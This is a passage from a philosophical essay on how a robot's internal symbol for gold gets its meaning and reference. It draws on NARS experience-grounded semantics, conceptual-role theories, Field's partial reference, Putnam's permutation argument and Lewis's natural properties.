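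Sloman also thinks that a system's history has no bearing on what its symbols do now. He claims that random events could assemble a machine with the same states as one that evolved. He would presumably say, then, that Swampman has thoughts straight away, except about particular people and places it had never encountered. Teleosemanticists would reply that he has explained what the machine does but not what would count as a mistake. The growing network provides part of an answer, since verdicts can conflict, but a small or isolated network may never produce a conflict.

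### Wang's experience-grounded semantics

The computer scientist Pei Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, turned the idea of meaning as a place in a network into exact definitions. They belong to a reasoning program called NARS, which takes in sentences in a formal language, draws conclusions and answers questions. The basic sentence is S → P, meaning roughly that S is a kind of P. For any term T:

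- The extension of T is the set of terms x for which the system has x → T, such as "raven" for "bird".
- The intension of T is the set of terms x for which it has T → x, such as "animal" for "bird".

In NARS, the meaning of a term is its extension and intension together. If "bird" has never come up, it has no meaning. When NARS receives the sentence "bird → animal", both "bird" and "animal" gain a little meaning, and every further sentence about birds adds to the meaning of "bird".

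NARS rarely has conclusive evidence, so it gives each sentence two numbers based on the evidence so far. Positive evidence for S → P is anything in the extension of S that is also in the extension of P, and anything in the intension of P that is also in the intension of S. Negative evidence is anything in the extension of S or the intension of P that fails to carry over. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w is the total, then

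frequency f = w⁺/w and confidence c = w/(w + k)

where k is a constant, normally 1.

Suppose our robot uses this method to assess "K → dense thing". It has classed stones 7, 12 and 30 as K. The first two are dense, but stone 30 is pyrite and isn't. The robot has also learned that dense things are solid and that they sink in water, and that K things do both. That makes four positive pieces of evidence out of five:

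f = 4/5 = 0.8 and c = 5/(5 + 1) ≈ 0.83

Confidence measures how stable the frequency is. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online textbook on NARS, describes it as the current evidence's share of the total after k more pieces arrive. One more negative case would lower the robot's frequency from 0.8 to 4/6, or about 0.67. If the robot had 80 positive cases out of 100, the confidence would be 0.99, and one more negative case would lower the frequency only to 0.79. Confidence can approach 1 but never reach it, because new evidence is always possible.

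The network also grows by inference. From "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black", NARS can conclude that birds are black, with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5, because ravens count as a single piece of evidence. A later sentence about swans could lower the frequency.

Wang contrasts this with model-theoretic semantics, the standard approach in logic. There, an interpretation assigns each term an object or set in a domain, and a sentence is true if it matches the facts of that domain. K might stand for the set of 100 gold stones, and nothing the robot learned would change that. Wang objects that such an interpretation gives K a meaning for us, but the robot has no access to it and can't use it to decide anything. The standard approach also assumes a complete and consistent description of the world, whereas a system's experience is incomplete and may contain contradictions.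 He accepts the approach for mathematics, where these assumptions hold.

This seems right as a description of what NARS has to work with. But it has an awkward consequence for error, because Wang defines truth as well as meaning by the system's experience. Suppose the robot's only teacher is the dealer who takes pyrite for gold, and every pyrite stone it has heard about was said to be K. "Pyrite → K" then has a frequency of 1. Wang allows an observer with more evidence to call the sentence false, and the robot may later do so itself. But if it is scrapped before then, it was never wrong by its own standard, though most people would say that it was wrong all along and never found out.

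### Do the symbols ever reach the world?

Wang's view is close to the conceptual-role theory of the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who compared using a language to playing a game. On this theory, a predicate's meaning is its role in the game, which has three kinds of move. The first goes from an observation into the game, as when the camera detects a stone and K switches on. The second goes from one position in the game to another, as when the robot infers from K that the stone is dense. The third goes from the game to an action, such as closing the gripper.

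William Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, builds on Sellars and illustrates the most common objection with a line from Lewis Carroll, "All mimsy were the borogoves". Suppose someone tells you that borogoves are things that can be mimsy, and that being mimsy is something borogoves can be. You have learned a link between two words, but you don't know what either is about. Adding ten more nonsense words, each linked to the others, wouldn't seem to help.

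The philosopher David Lewis made the same complaint in 1972 about theories that explain a sentence by translating it into special symbols, a language he mockingly called "Markerese". He argued that we can know the translation without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true. Harnad compared the problem to going round and round in a dictionary. If every symbol gets its meaning from other symbols, it's hard to see how any of them could be about gold.

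Sloman replies that the circle isn't empty, because a complex set of links among symbols fits some possible worlds and not others. He agrees that the symbols need a causal link to be about this world, but says one link can serve many symbols, as the scale did for K and J. He is conceding part of the objection, since a network with no causal links to the world could not refer to the Tower of London.

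Wang gives two answers. The first is that the meaning of a term in NARS consists of its relations to other terms, and the system acquired those relations by interacting with its environment. Building the meaning out of the other terms' meanings would be circular, but NARS doesn't do that. The second is that the program's rules respond directly to the arrow "→", so the arrow has one meaning from the start. In *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience*, Wang adds that a network can include sensors and motors as nodes, and that the same account of meaning would apply.

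These answers show that the definitions aren't circular, but not that the terms are about the right things. Suppose, as in Putnam's Twin Earth story, that people on another planet type the same sentences into a copy of NARS, but about a different yellow metal. That copy would build the same network as the one on Earth. If "gold" is about gold only in the Earth copy, the difference must come from what the people typing had seen. Wang could count this as part of the system's experience, but then the causal link to gold would fix the meaning, as it did in Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about uranium.

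Rapaport answers by questioning whether symbols need to be connected to the world at all. He argues that we understand a new set of symbols by matching it to one we already understand. An English speaker learns the French word "chat" by linking it to "cat", and might link "cat" to a mental image of the animal. This can't go on forever, so we must understand some system in its own terms, by being used to working with it. He thinks that what people call grounding links one internal item to another, and that only some of these items come from perception. He accepts that cats exist and cause images of cats. But nobody can step outside their own mind to compare an image with the cat, so the outside connection can't help explain how they understand the word.

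In the same spirit, he replies to Lewis that a robot needs to know only the conditions under which it should believe "stone 412 is K", not those under which the sentence is true. The conditions for belief depend on the robot's other beliefs.

Rapaport is right that a causal link to gold makes no difference to the robot's conclusions unless the link leaves some trace inside the robot. But he is explaining how a system uses its symbols, whereas the circularity objection is about what the symbols refer to. If the robot grabs pyrite and its other beliefs all support doing so, Rapaport can say that it followed its own rules correctly. To say that it mistook pyrite for gold, we need a relation to gold that isn't only another belief. Gilbert Harman, whose version of the theory Rapaport otherwise largely accepts, kept relations to things in the world as part of a concept's role. Harman's version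 seems better for explaining what K refers to.

### Whether two systems can share a meaning

Another objection is that if every link counts towards the meaning of K, two robots that have learned different things about gold don't mean the same thing by K. The camera robot and the weighing robot couldn't disagree about stone 412, because one would be denying something the other had never asserted. A robot that changed its mind about the stone also couldn't disagree with its own earlier judgement, since learning that stone 412 is K changes the extension of K and so, on Wang's definition, its meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this objection in the early 1990s, arguing that such theories would make it impossible for people to understand one another.

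On Carnap's approach, only the sentences that introduce K give it its meaning, so the verdict on a particular stone doesn't affect what K means. But this requires a way to separate those sentences from the rest, which is difficult, as the platinum nugget example showed.

Wang accepts that no two people have exactly the same concepts, but he thinks they understand each other well enough because they live in the same world and talk to each other, so their experiences overlap. Rapaport, in *What Did You Mean by That?*, similarly argues that people can repair misunderstandings by negotiating what they mean. The two robots might discover that one calls a stone K because of its colour and the other because of its density, and agree to rely on the scale.

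People settle such disputes in roughly this way, and similarity of meaning is enough for many purposes. But the negotiation works best if both robots were referring to the same substance from the start. If they weren't, the camera robot has only adopted its neighbour's way of using K by accepting the scale's result, rather than corrected a mistake about gold. The links inside the two networks don't determine which of these has happened, because that depends on whether K referred to the same thing before and after the change.

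## Whether reference holds still while meaning changes

Suppose the robot sorts the 1,000 stones by camera and keeps a log of the 110 that switched K on. The engineers then give it the scale, and it adopts the rule that a stone is K if and only if its density is above 15. It re-sorts its bins, removing 15 pyrite stones from K and adding the 5 gold ones the camera had missed. The old log still lists those 15 pyrite stones as K, and it isn't obvious what to say about those entries.

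If K referred to gold all along, the robot has learned something about gold, and the entries were mistakes from the start. If the scale gave K a new meaning, the robot now uses K to represent something different, and the entries may be true in the old sense of K. Or perhaps nothing had settled whether K covered pyrite, in which case the entries were neither true nor false, and the scale made K's meaning more definite.

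### Samples and their hidden nature

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many people that reference stays the same while meaning changes, at least for words like "water" and "gold". Putnam set part of the Twin Earth story in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry. A person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth both thought of water as the clear liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst. Yet Putnam held that the word already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because people on each planet used it for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in their own lakes. Chemists later discovered what that liquid was without changing what the word referred to.

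Kripke made a similar argument about gold in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). People recognise gold partly by its colour, but they could discover that it is really blue and only looks yellow because of a trick of the light in the mines. They would then conclude that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. Kripke also argued that pyrite isn't a kind of gold, even though it can look just like gold to a non-expert.

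On this view, almost any belief about a substance can change while the word keeps its reference, because the word is still linked to the original samples. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, points out that this makes reference historical. A word doesn't immediately change its meaning when its users move somewhere else. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, discusses a traveller from Earth who lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home "Surrounded by water". By Putnam's reasoning, the message is false. Likewise, if K got its reference from gold samples, moving the robot to a pyrite mine wouldn't make K refer to pyrite.

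### What makes gold the kind that was sampled

To apply this to the robot, we have to say which samples gave K its reference. The obvious candidates are the 110 stones that switched K on in training, of which 95 were gold and 15 were pyrite. Putnam allowed for a few impure samples as long as most of the samples shared a nature, and 86% of these stones were gold. But all 110 were minerals, so if K referred to the kind that covers the most samples, it would refer to minerals. We could instead choose the narrowest kind that covers most of the samples, but then we would have to say how many is enough. If there had been 60 gold stones and 50 pyrite ones, K might refer to both, as "jade" refers to two minerals, nephrite and jadeite.

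Pure samples don't solve the problem either, because a gold nugget is also a metal, a chemical element and a valuable object. The robot's rule "K is whatever is the same as these" doesn't specify in what respect it has to be the same. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because something has to make it true that the robot sampled the nuggets as gold and not as metal. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend a causal theory, concluded that whoever introduces a word must also have some general description in mind, such as "substance".

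The robot may have no such description. Its training could help determine what K refers to, since a box that included lead and silver would have taught it not to grab every metal. But if the box had no platinum, training wouldn't distinguish "gold" from "gold or platinum". How the robot generalises could also help. Suppose it finds that one K stone conducts electricity, and then expects other K stones to do so, but not grey ones. It is then treating K stones as a group that shares more than a look. A robot whose only response to K is to close its gripper gives us no similar evidence.

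So the externalist answer seems incomplete without K's history of selection or its conceptual role. Philosophers of science have reached similar conclusions about people. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, uses the biological term "homology" to argue that the causal theory is incomplete even for natural kinds, and that adding descriptions of the referent doesn't fully repair it. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports the complaint that the causal theory makes reference too easy. For example, eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for whatever accounts for burning. Oxygen accounts for much of what happens in burning, but few people would say the chemists were talking about oxygen. Hao proposes combining causes with descriptions, because descriptions alone have trouble explaining how scientists with different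 theories can refer to the same thing.

### If every new link changes the meaning

A strict conceptual-role theory such as Wang's implies the second answer, that the robot changed the subject, because K now has a new link to density. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made a comparable claim about physics in a passage that *Meaning spaces* quotes. He held that Newton's word "mass" and Einstein's refer to different things, because Newtonian mass never changes into anything else, while Einstein's can change into energy.

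Fodor and Lepore, who objected that no two systems would then share a concept, traced the problem to two widely held ideas:

1. At least some of a concept's links to other concepts determine its meaning.
2. There is no principled way to separate those links from the rest.

Fodor and Lepore would rather give up the idea that a representation's links to other representations determine its meaning than accept that all of them do. If every link counted, two people would rarely share a belief or desire, and psychology's generalisations are about people who share them.

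In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore also argue from the way concepts combine. Suppose the robot learns that wet gold slips out of its gripper, although dry gold doesn't, and neither do wet stones in general. The link to slipping is now part of the role of "wet K", but the robot couldn't have worked it out from the roles of "wet" and "K" alone. The meaning of "wet K", however, should depend only on the meanings of its parts, or we couldn't explain how anyone understands new combinations. So meaning doesn't seem to be the same as role. A defender could reply that the link to slipping is just a fact about wet gold, not part of the meaning, but this again requires the distinction that the second idea rules out.

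Block answers the first objection by replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. He hopes this will help in the way that degrees of belief helped decision theorists avoid some puzzles about belief. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) also grants that holism has these problems in principle but argues that it can avoid them in practice.

Fodor and Lepore replied that similarity of meaning relies on sameness of meaning. If we say that two robots agree on nine of the ten links for K, and one of those nine is a link to "dense", we are assuming that "dense" means the same in both. If its meaning is only similar, the same question arises about the links of "dense". This reply is less worrying when both robots have the same model of scale, because we can then match those links by their causes, although that means relying on something outside the network.

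Even if we can measure how similar two roles are, we can't tell from that whether the log is correct, because a very small difference in role can make a large difference in reference. Suppose the robot had set its density threshold at 4 instead of 15. Only that number in K's role would change. But pyrite has a density of about 5, so if the grey stones are ordinary light rock, K would cover 120 stones and the 15 entries would all be correct.

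### Newtonian mass

Hartry Field worked out the third answer in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), using the same example as Kuhn. Relativity has two quantities where Newton had one. Proper mass is the mass of a body as someone moving along with it would measure it. Relativistic mass is the body's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, c, and it grows with the body's speed, v:

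relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Before Einstein, physicists believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body has the same mass for every observer, but no quantity fits both beliefs. A body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram, moving at 60% of the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of 1/0.8 = 1.25 kilograms and a momentum of 0.75, in kilograms times the speed of light. Multiplying relativistic mass by velocity gives the right momentum, since 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, but relativistic mass differs between observers. Proper mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity gives a momentum of only 0.6.

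Newton's followers had no way to notice this, because even at the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two quantities differ by only about five parts in a billion. Field therefore saw no good reason to say that "mass" had meant one of them rather than the other. It would also be strange to say that the word referred to nothing, because physicists used it to say many true things. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, the word partially referred to both quantities, and there was no fact about which one it meant.

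A sentence with such a word is true if it comes out true on every candidate, false if it comes out false on every candidate, and otherwise neither.

| Sentence | Relativistic mass | Proper mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | true | false | neither |
| Mass is the same for every observer | false | true | neither |
| Both of the above | false | false | false |
| The Earth has more mass than the Moon | true | true | true |

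The third row shows how Newtonian mechanics could be false as a whole even though neither principle was definitely false. The last row shows how people could know facts about mass before anyone had distinguished the two quantities. Physicists later did so, and "mass" now usually means proper mass. Field called such a change a refinement, because the word loses some of its candidate referents and gains no new ones.

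### K before and after weighing

We can treat K the same way. Before the robot got its scale, K had three candidates: gold, either gold or pyrite, and yellow reflection. We'll assume for now that nothing favoured one over the others.

| Stones | Gold? | Gold or pyrite? | Yellow reflection? | "This is K" before weighing | "This is K" after weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 clean gold | yes | yes | yes | true | true |
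| 5 dirty gold | yes | yes | no | neither | true |
| 15 clean pyrite | no | yes | yes | neither | false |
| 5 dirty pyrite | no | yes | no | neither | false |
| 880 grey | no | no | no | false | false |

Before the stones were weighed, K was definitely true of 95 stones and definitely false of 880, and the other 25 were unsettled. The log therefore contained 95 true entries and no definitely false ones. The density rule fits only the first candidate, so K is now definitely true or false of each of the 1,000 stones. If the robot repeated its 15 pyrite entries today, they would be false, although they were neither true nor false when it first made them.

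K still isn't completely definite. "Gold or platinum" fits the density rule as well as "gold" does, and the two differ only for stones the robot has never encountered. This also makes it less urgent to decide which of the robot's rules are part of K's definition. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise in this respect, but that the imprecision normally leaves no doubt about what the terms refer to. The same 100 stones in the box are K whether its definition includes the density rule, the acid test or both, so the choice doesn't matter until someone brings in a platinum nugget.

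Field's method has a logical drawback. "This pyrite stone was K or it wasn't" is true, because it holds for every candidate, yet neither half of the sentence was true before weighing. Some people find that hard to accept, but it seems better than inventing a fact about what K meant.

A more serious problem is how to draw up the list of candidates. Physics supplied Field's list, and each quantity on it fitted about as much of what Newtonians believed as the other did. We made the robot's list ourselves. If we let in every odd set of stones that fits the robot's behaviour, far more than 25 stones could be unsettled. (The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that reference was inscrutable in roughly this way for every word.)

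The earlier facts may also have favored one candidate for what K referred to. If teleosemantics is right and K already had the function of tracking gold, the 15 entries were mistakes, and the robot learned more about gold from the scale. If the dealer's labels had instead given K the function of tracking gold or pyrite, K's reference did change. Field's answer is right only if the earlier facts did not favor one candidate over the others.

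### Cases that nobody has met yet

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that most ordinary predicates are unsettled for some possible cases, which he called open texture in 1945. In one of his examples, chemists find a substance that passes every known test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. We have no rule for whether to call it gold, because nobody thought of making one.

Shapiro and Roberts quote Waismann's distinction between open texture and vagueness. We can make a vague word such as "pink" more precise by giving better rules, but we can never rule out every surprise. Shapiro (2025) similarly holds that, for an open-textured predicate, its use and all the other facts together leave some cases open. K is open in this way for platinum. According to Imocrante and Zanetti's *Why Open Texture?*, Waismann concluded that there is often no fact about whether a discovery has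 changed what a word means or only what people believe, and this conclusion applies directly to the robot.

The word "gold" could easily have come to include platinum. Jackman points out that platinum passed the standard tests for gold until the eighteenth century. By the time miners found large deposits of platinum in South Africa in the 1920s, chemists could already distinguish the two metals. If that platinum had come into circulation before modern chemistry, people might have counted both metals as types of gold, as they count nephrite and jadeite as types of jade. People today would then say that seventeenth-century speakers had meant gold or platinum by "gold", whereas we usually say they meant gold.

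Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, describes an islander named Edwin. On his island, all the birds fly and nothing else does. His people call these animals "aves" and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. One day Edwin sees a plane in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands, he concludes that some aves aren't alive and thinks he has always meant "flying thing" by the word. If he had first seen the plane on the ground, he would have called it something else. On seeing it take off, he would have concluded that some flying things aren't aves and thought he had always meant "bird".

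*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* attributes the example to the philosopher Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982). Wilson concludes, much as Field does, that earlier use left open what the word applied to, and an accident of history then settled it. In his later book *Wandering Significance*, which Milkov (2010) reviews, Wilson describes much of a language's possible use as "currently formless", because nobody has yet settled how to use its words in situations where they rarely come up.

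Jackman prefers to accept Edwin's own account. On this view, later use helps to determine what a word meant earlier, so in the history where the plane was flying, Edwin meant "flying thing" all along. This doesn't require the future to cause anything in the past, just as someone can hold the losing ticket today because of tomorrow's draw. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin's belief would need to have had a gap to be filled by events that hadn't happened yet. A similar gap for the hidden structure of water is less mysterious, because the water in the lakes already had that structure.

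Edwin's sense that he hasn't changed the meaning is weak evidence, since he would have had it in either history. A robot makes the difficulty clearer because engineers can copy its software. Suppose they make two copies of K's network and give one a scale and the other a light meter. The first copy comes to use K for gold, crosses out the 15 pyrite entries in its log and adds the gold stones it had missed. The second comes to use K for yellow reflection and leaves the log as it was. Both developments actually happen, so later use supports two answers about what K meant in the log. Jackman accepts that a word's extension can remain indeterminate, and would probably say that K's did. But then it would be odd to say that K would definitely have meant gold if the engineers had never switched on the second copy. Wilson and Field can say that K's meaning was open on the day of the copying, whatever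 happened next.

### One factor in the head and another in the world

Block rejects our assumption so far that K has a single meaning, which either changed or didn't. He divides meaning into conceptual role, which is entirely inside the head, and the relation between the representation and what it refers to. When the robot gets its scale, K's role certainly changes, but what K refers to may stay the same. If it does, we don't have to choose between saying that the meaning changed and saying that the robot learned more about the same thing.

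Block has good reasons for keeping both role and reference. Suppose he and his duplicate on Twin Earth are each standing next to a swimming pool with their trousers on fire. Each thinks "water puts out fires" and jumps in. They are thinking about different liquids, but their thoughts have the same role, which explains why both jump. Two thoughts can also share a reference but differ in role. When Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", both thoughts are about him. But if he has forgotten who he is, only the first will make him jump out of the way.

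The division also helps with Fodor's complaint that a program's symbols are only about other things in the program. Conceptual role doesn't have to explain what a symbol is about, because the other factor does. Harman needs only one factor, because his conceptual roles extend to things in the world. Block replies that if we divide Harman's roles at the skin, the part inside is Block's own first factor and the part outside looks like an ordinary theory of reference.

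But a theory with two factors has to explain why they belong together. Fodor and Lepore asked what would prevent a thought from having the role of "4 is prime" and the truth conditions of "water is wet". A milder mismatch is possible for K. Its role might fit gold, because the robot infers that K stones are dense, while its causal links are to yellow things. The robot makes a mistake when a pyrite stone switches K on only if K's role counts for more than its causal links in fixing what K refers to, and we can't assume that it does.

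Block thinks that a term's role determines what kind of relation to the world counts as reference. He uses Kripke's example, in which Moses did none of the things in the Bible and was really an Egyptian fig merchant who made up stories about himself. Most of us would say that Moses never did those things, not that there was no Moses. According to Block, this reaction is part of the role that names have in our thinking, and it is why a causal theory is true of names. If we had used "Moses" as shorthand for the biblical description, we would have reacted differently and another theory would have been true. But the role doesn't determine which person "Moses" refers to, because that depends on who is at the other end of the causal chain.

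We could look for this in two robots that discover that some yellow K stones are much less dense than others. One might stop applying K to the less dense stones and start looking for whatever the denser ones have in common. The other might keep K for everything yellow and record that some K stones are less dense. Even if their earlier samples were identical, on Block's account the first robot's K works like the name of a substance and the second's like the name of a look. That would solve part of the qua problem. A robot whose K only closes a gripper has neither reaction, so the question would stay open for it.

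Block was willing to settle for a theory of human meaning only, so applying it to machines is our extension. He also describes it as more of a framework than a theory. The main gap in the robot case is that we described the robot as finding some stones less dense. If its scale state is only about numbers on a dial, the first robot has sorted its stones by dial readings, and its K may not name a substance. We can infer from K's role what sort of thing K refers to only if some of the robot's other states already refer to something.

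## How indeterminacy arises and how much structure removes it

Suppose none of the robot's states refer to anything yet. We could then try to settle all their referents at once by looking for the interpretation that best fits everything the robot does and accepts. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that far too many interpretations would fit.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

We could be unsure what K means simply because we lack evidence. Suppose the engineers have lost the training records, and nobody remembers whether the labels came from acid tests or from the dealer who took pyrite for gold. If teleosemantics is right, K has the function of tracking gold in the first case and gold or pyrite in the second. If we found the records, we would know which function K has.

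Now suppose we have the records and also know every weight in the network, every stone and every cause. If two candidates still fit equally well, nothing else we could discover would favor one over the other. There would then be no fact about which of them K means, and philosophers call this semantic indeterminacy.

Quine thought that translation is full of such ties. In his best-known example, a linguist studying an untranslated language sees a rabbit run past, hears a speaker say "gavagai", and writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and brief stages in a rabbit's life, and the word could therefore apply to any of these.

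Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist might point to an ear and then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. An ear and a foot are different parts, so a "yes" would rule out rabbit parts if the word the linguist translated as "same" does mean "same". But if it means "belongs to the same animal as", then "yes" is also the right answer for parts. The linguist can always keep an odd translation of one word by changing the translation of another.

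In practice linguists choose "rabbit" because, according to Quine, they follow an unspoken maxim that a short expression probably refers to an enduring thing that moves as a whole against its background (quoted in *Quine’s indeterminacies*, 2013). Quine accepted the maxim as a working method but denied that it has any objective basis.

This denial needs the further premise that use alone determines reference. Without it, many translations could fit how people use their words and there could still be a fact about what those words refer to. Nimtz (2005) sets out the argument in these steps and holds that even someone who accepts the premise can avoid the conclusion. Quine's notion of use covered everything speakers are disposed to say, whether or not anyone ever finds out, but it left out the history of selection and the causes that earlier sections considered. If those also help determine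 reference, the fact that several translations fit use equally well shows only that one kind of evidence doesn't settle reference.

### Shuffling three stones

Quine's example relies on things that always occur together, such as rabbits and their parts, but Putnam's permutation argument doesn't, so its conclusion is much stranger.

Suppose the robot's world contains only a gold nugget, a piece of slate and a pebble, listed from heaviest to lightest. The robot has the labels a, b and c for them, the predicate K, and a relation H that we take to mean "is heavier than". Now suppose we leave the stones as they are but change what every symbol stands for, replacing the nugget with the slate, the slate with the pebble, and the pebble with the nugget. The label a, for example, now stands for the slate.

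| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| a | nugget | slate |
| b | slate | pebble |
| c | pebble | nugget |
| K | true of the nugget only | true of the slate only |
| H | nugget to slate, nugget to pebble, slate to pebble | slate to pebble, slate to nugget, pebble to nugget |

The sentence "a is K" is true on the intended interpretation because the nugget is gold, and true on the shuffled one because a now stands for the slate and K is true of the slate. "b is H to c" is also true on both, and "c is K" is false on both. The general claim "some K thing is H to everything else" is true on both too, although the nugget makes it true on the intended interpretation and the slate makes it true on the shuffled one.

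Any sentence the robot could add would be true under both interpretations or false under both. A simple sentence is true if its predicate or relation applies to the things its labels stand for, and the shuffle changed both assignments in the same way. The truth of a longer sentence depends only on simple ones and on words like "and", "not" and "every". The shuffle keeps all three stones, so "every stone" still covers the same stones. The same method works for all six orderings of three stones, and for any ordering of a thousand.

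Quine used a similar device, the proxy function, which he defined as an explicit one-to-one transformation of all the objects we take to exist (quoted in Reynolds, *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*). In Putnam's version, as PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarizes it, "cat" might turn out to apply to cherries. Putnam later extended the method to possible situations, choosing new meanings that kept a whole sentence true in exactly the same circumstances as before. So asking what the robot would accept if its stones were different doesn't remove the indeterminacy.

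Phillips (2023), in *Value-based interpretationism*, points out that we can assign many different sets of objects to the concepts in a network of inferences without changing the network. This is a problem for a pure conceptual-role theory, because if no concept in the network gets its content in some other way, none has determinate content.

### An ideal theory that can't be false

Putnam aimed the argument at a view he called metaphysical realism. A metaphysical realist thinks that even the best possible theory could be false. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), Putnam argued against this in roughly the following way:

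1. Take an ideal theory, which is consistent, simple and elegant, and which predicts every observation correctly.
2. Because it is consistent, logic guarantees that it has a model, which is a collection of objects and relations that makes all its sentences true.
3. If the world contains enough things, we can pair each object in the model with a thing in the world.
4. We can then reinterpret the theory's terms through this pairing, so that the theory is true of the world.

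The realist will object that this isn't the intended interpretation. Putnam asked what could make another interpretation the intended one, given that this one already fits every observation and every principle we accept. If nothing could, an ideal theory can't be false. By the same argument, the robot might be unable to make mistakes, because any consistent set of beliefs it holds would come out true on some interpretation.

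Observation fixes some meanings, as Putnam (1980) allows in *Models and Reality*, but it leaves others open. If we fix what K and H apply to for every stone within reach of the robot's sensors, we can still shuffle the stones buried inside a mountain. If we fix only the sensor readings, we can shuffle everything outside the robot, including the stones in front of it.

Putnam also used the argument against procedural semantics, and his complaint was much like Fodor's. Unlike Fodor, he didn't think that causes could connect a program's symbols to things outside the computer.

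### Just more theory

The natural reply to the shuffle is that gold causes K to switch on and slate doesn't. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". Suppose the engineers give the robot a word for "causes" and the sentence "K applies to whatever causes K to switch on". On the intended interpretation, the nugget causes K to switch on. On the shuffled one, we also reinterpret "causes" so that it relates the slate to K. The new sentence is then true on both interpretations. Putnam wrote that it could rule out the shuffled one only if "causes" were already attached to one relation by "metaphysical glue".

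Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answers that a causal constraint requires an interpretation to give K a referent that really has the right causal link to K. He says Putnam mistakes this for a requirement that the robot's sentences about causes come out true. The original robot had no word for "causes", but gold still switched K on. So if reference depends on causes, the shuffled interpretation is wrong, whatever sentences the robot accepts.

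Putnam could ask what our own word "causes" refers to when we say this. Lewis, following Michael Devitt, thinks someone who keeps asking this question can't lose the debate, because every answer will contain more words to ask about. But this doesn't show that the answers are wrong. The words in an answer may refer to causes because of the causal link that the answer describes.

Lewis's reply seems right, and it is especially convincing for a robot, because we ask about its states in our own language. If we couldn't refer to causes or to gold, we couldn't describe the two interpretations that Putnam wants us to compare. But Lewis has only shown that causes *could* fix what K refers to. They rule out slate, which never triggered K, but as we saw, they don't clearly settle whether K refers to gold or yellow light.

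Putnam blamed the assumption that people could know everything about how to use a language and still have to find an interpretation for it, rather than concluding that "cat" might refer to cherries. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can", he wrote. He proposed that understanding a sentence means having mastered ways of verifying it, which makes it trivial that "cat" refers to cats. This may be a good answer for a language we already speak, but it is less helpful for K, because the robot's ways of verifying that a stone is K include a camera test that pyrite passes, and we want to know whether that result is an error.

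### Natural properties

Lewis accepts that a description can often give a new term its reference. For example, a detective can use "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever did certain things. But this works because the words in the description already refer. Lewis thinks Putnam refuted the idea that *all* our terms could get their reference this way, from everything we believe.

So something besides our beliefs has to limit the possible referents. Many philosophers would say that causes limit them, but Lewis prefers a constraint on the referents themselves. Groups of things that share a nature are more "eligible" to be what a term refers to than arbitrary collections are. In Lewis's ranking, silver things are more eligible than metal things, which are more eligible than green things. The countless groups whose members have nothing in common rank far below all three. The properties of basic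 physics, such as mass and charge, are the most eligible, and other properties rank lower the longer their definitions in terms of basic physics have to be.

This rules out the shuffled interpretation of the robot's symbols. A definition of the shuffled relation H would be much longer than "is heavier than", because it would have to say which stone took which place, and then which of the original stones was heavier. In the larger set of 1,000 stones, "gold" also has a short definition, as the element with 79 protons, whereas a definition of "gold or pyrite" has to cover both minerals. Yellow reflection is a matter of colour, like Lewis's green things. Unlike the earlier accounts, this one explains why K could mean gold even if its triggers and its training don't favour gold over the alternatives.

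Besides eligibility, Lewis wants an interpretation to make as many of the speaker's beliefs true as possible. For K, these two considerations conflict. Gold is the most natural candidate, but it makes 20 of the robot's classifications wrong, while yellow reflection makes none of them wrong. Lewis says that the right interpretation has the best balance of the two, but admits that how to weigh them against each other is vague. We therefore can't calculate what K means this way, and can only say that it probably doesn't mean slate.

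Putnam called such talk of elite properties "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are basic, and that people who trust physics should take this at face value. That's a reasonable defence of the ranking, but I'm less sure why physics should have so much influence on what a frog or a robot represents. Food matters to a frog, but a definition of "food" in physical terms would be very long. Lewis can say that in such cases a good fit makes up for low eligibility, but then we need some other account of what the frog's state has to fit.

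Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy remains, because some terms refer equally to two good candidates, as Field thought "mass" once did. He distinguished this moderate kind from the radical kind that Putnam described. He conceded in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. So natural properties help against Putnam's shuffle but do very little to settle what "gavagai" means.

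### Interpretation without natural properties

Phillips tries to rule out shuffled interpretations without ranking properties. The approach belongs to interpretationism, the view that a community's words mean whatever the best interpretation of the community assigns to them. If several interpretations fit what people say equally well, Phillips proposes choosing the one with the most value for the community.

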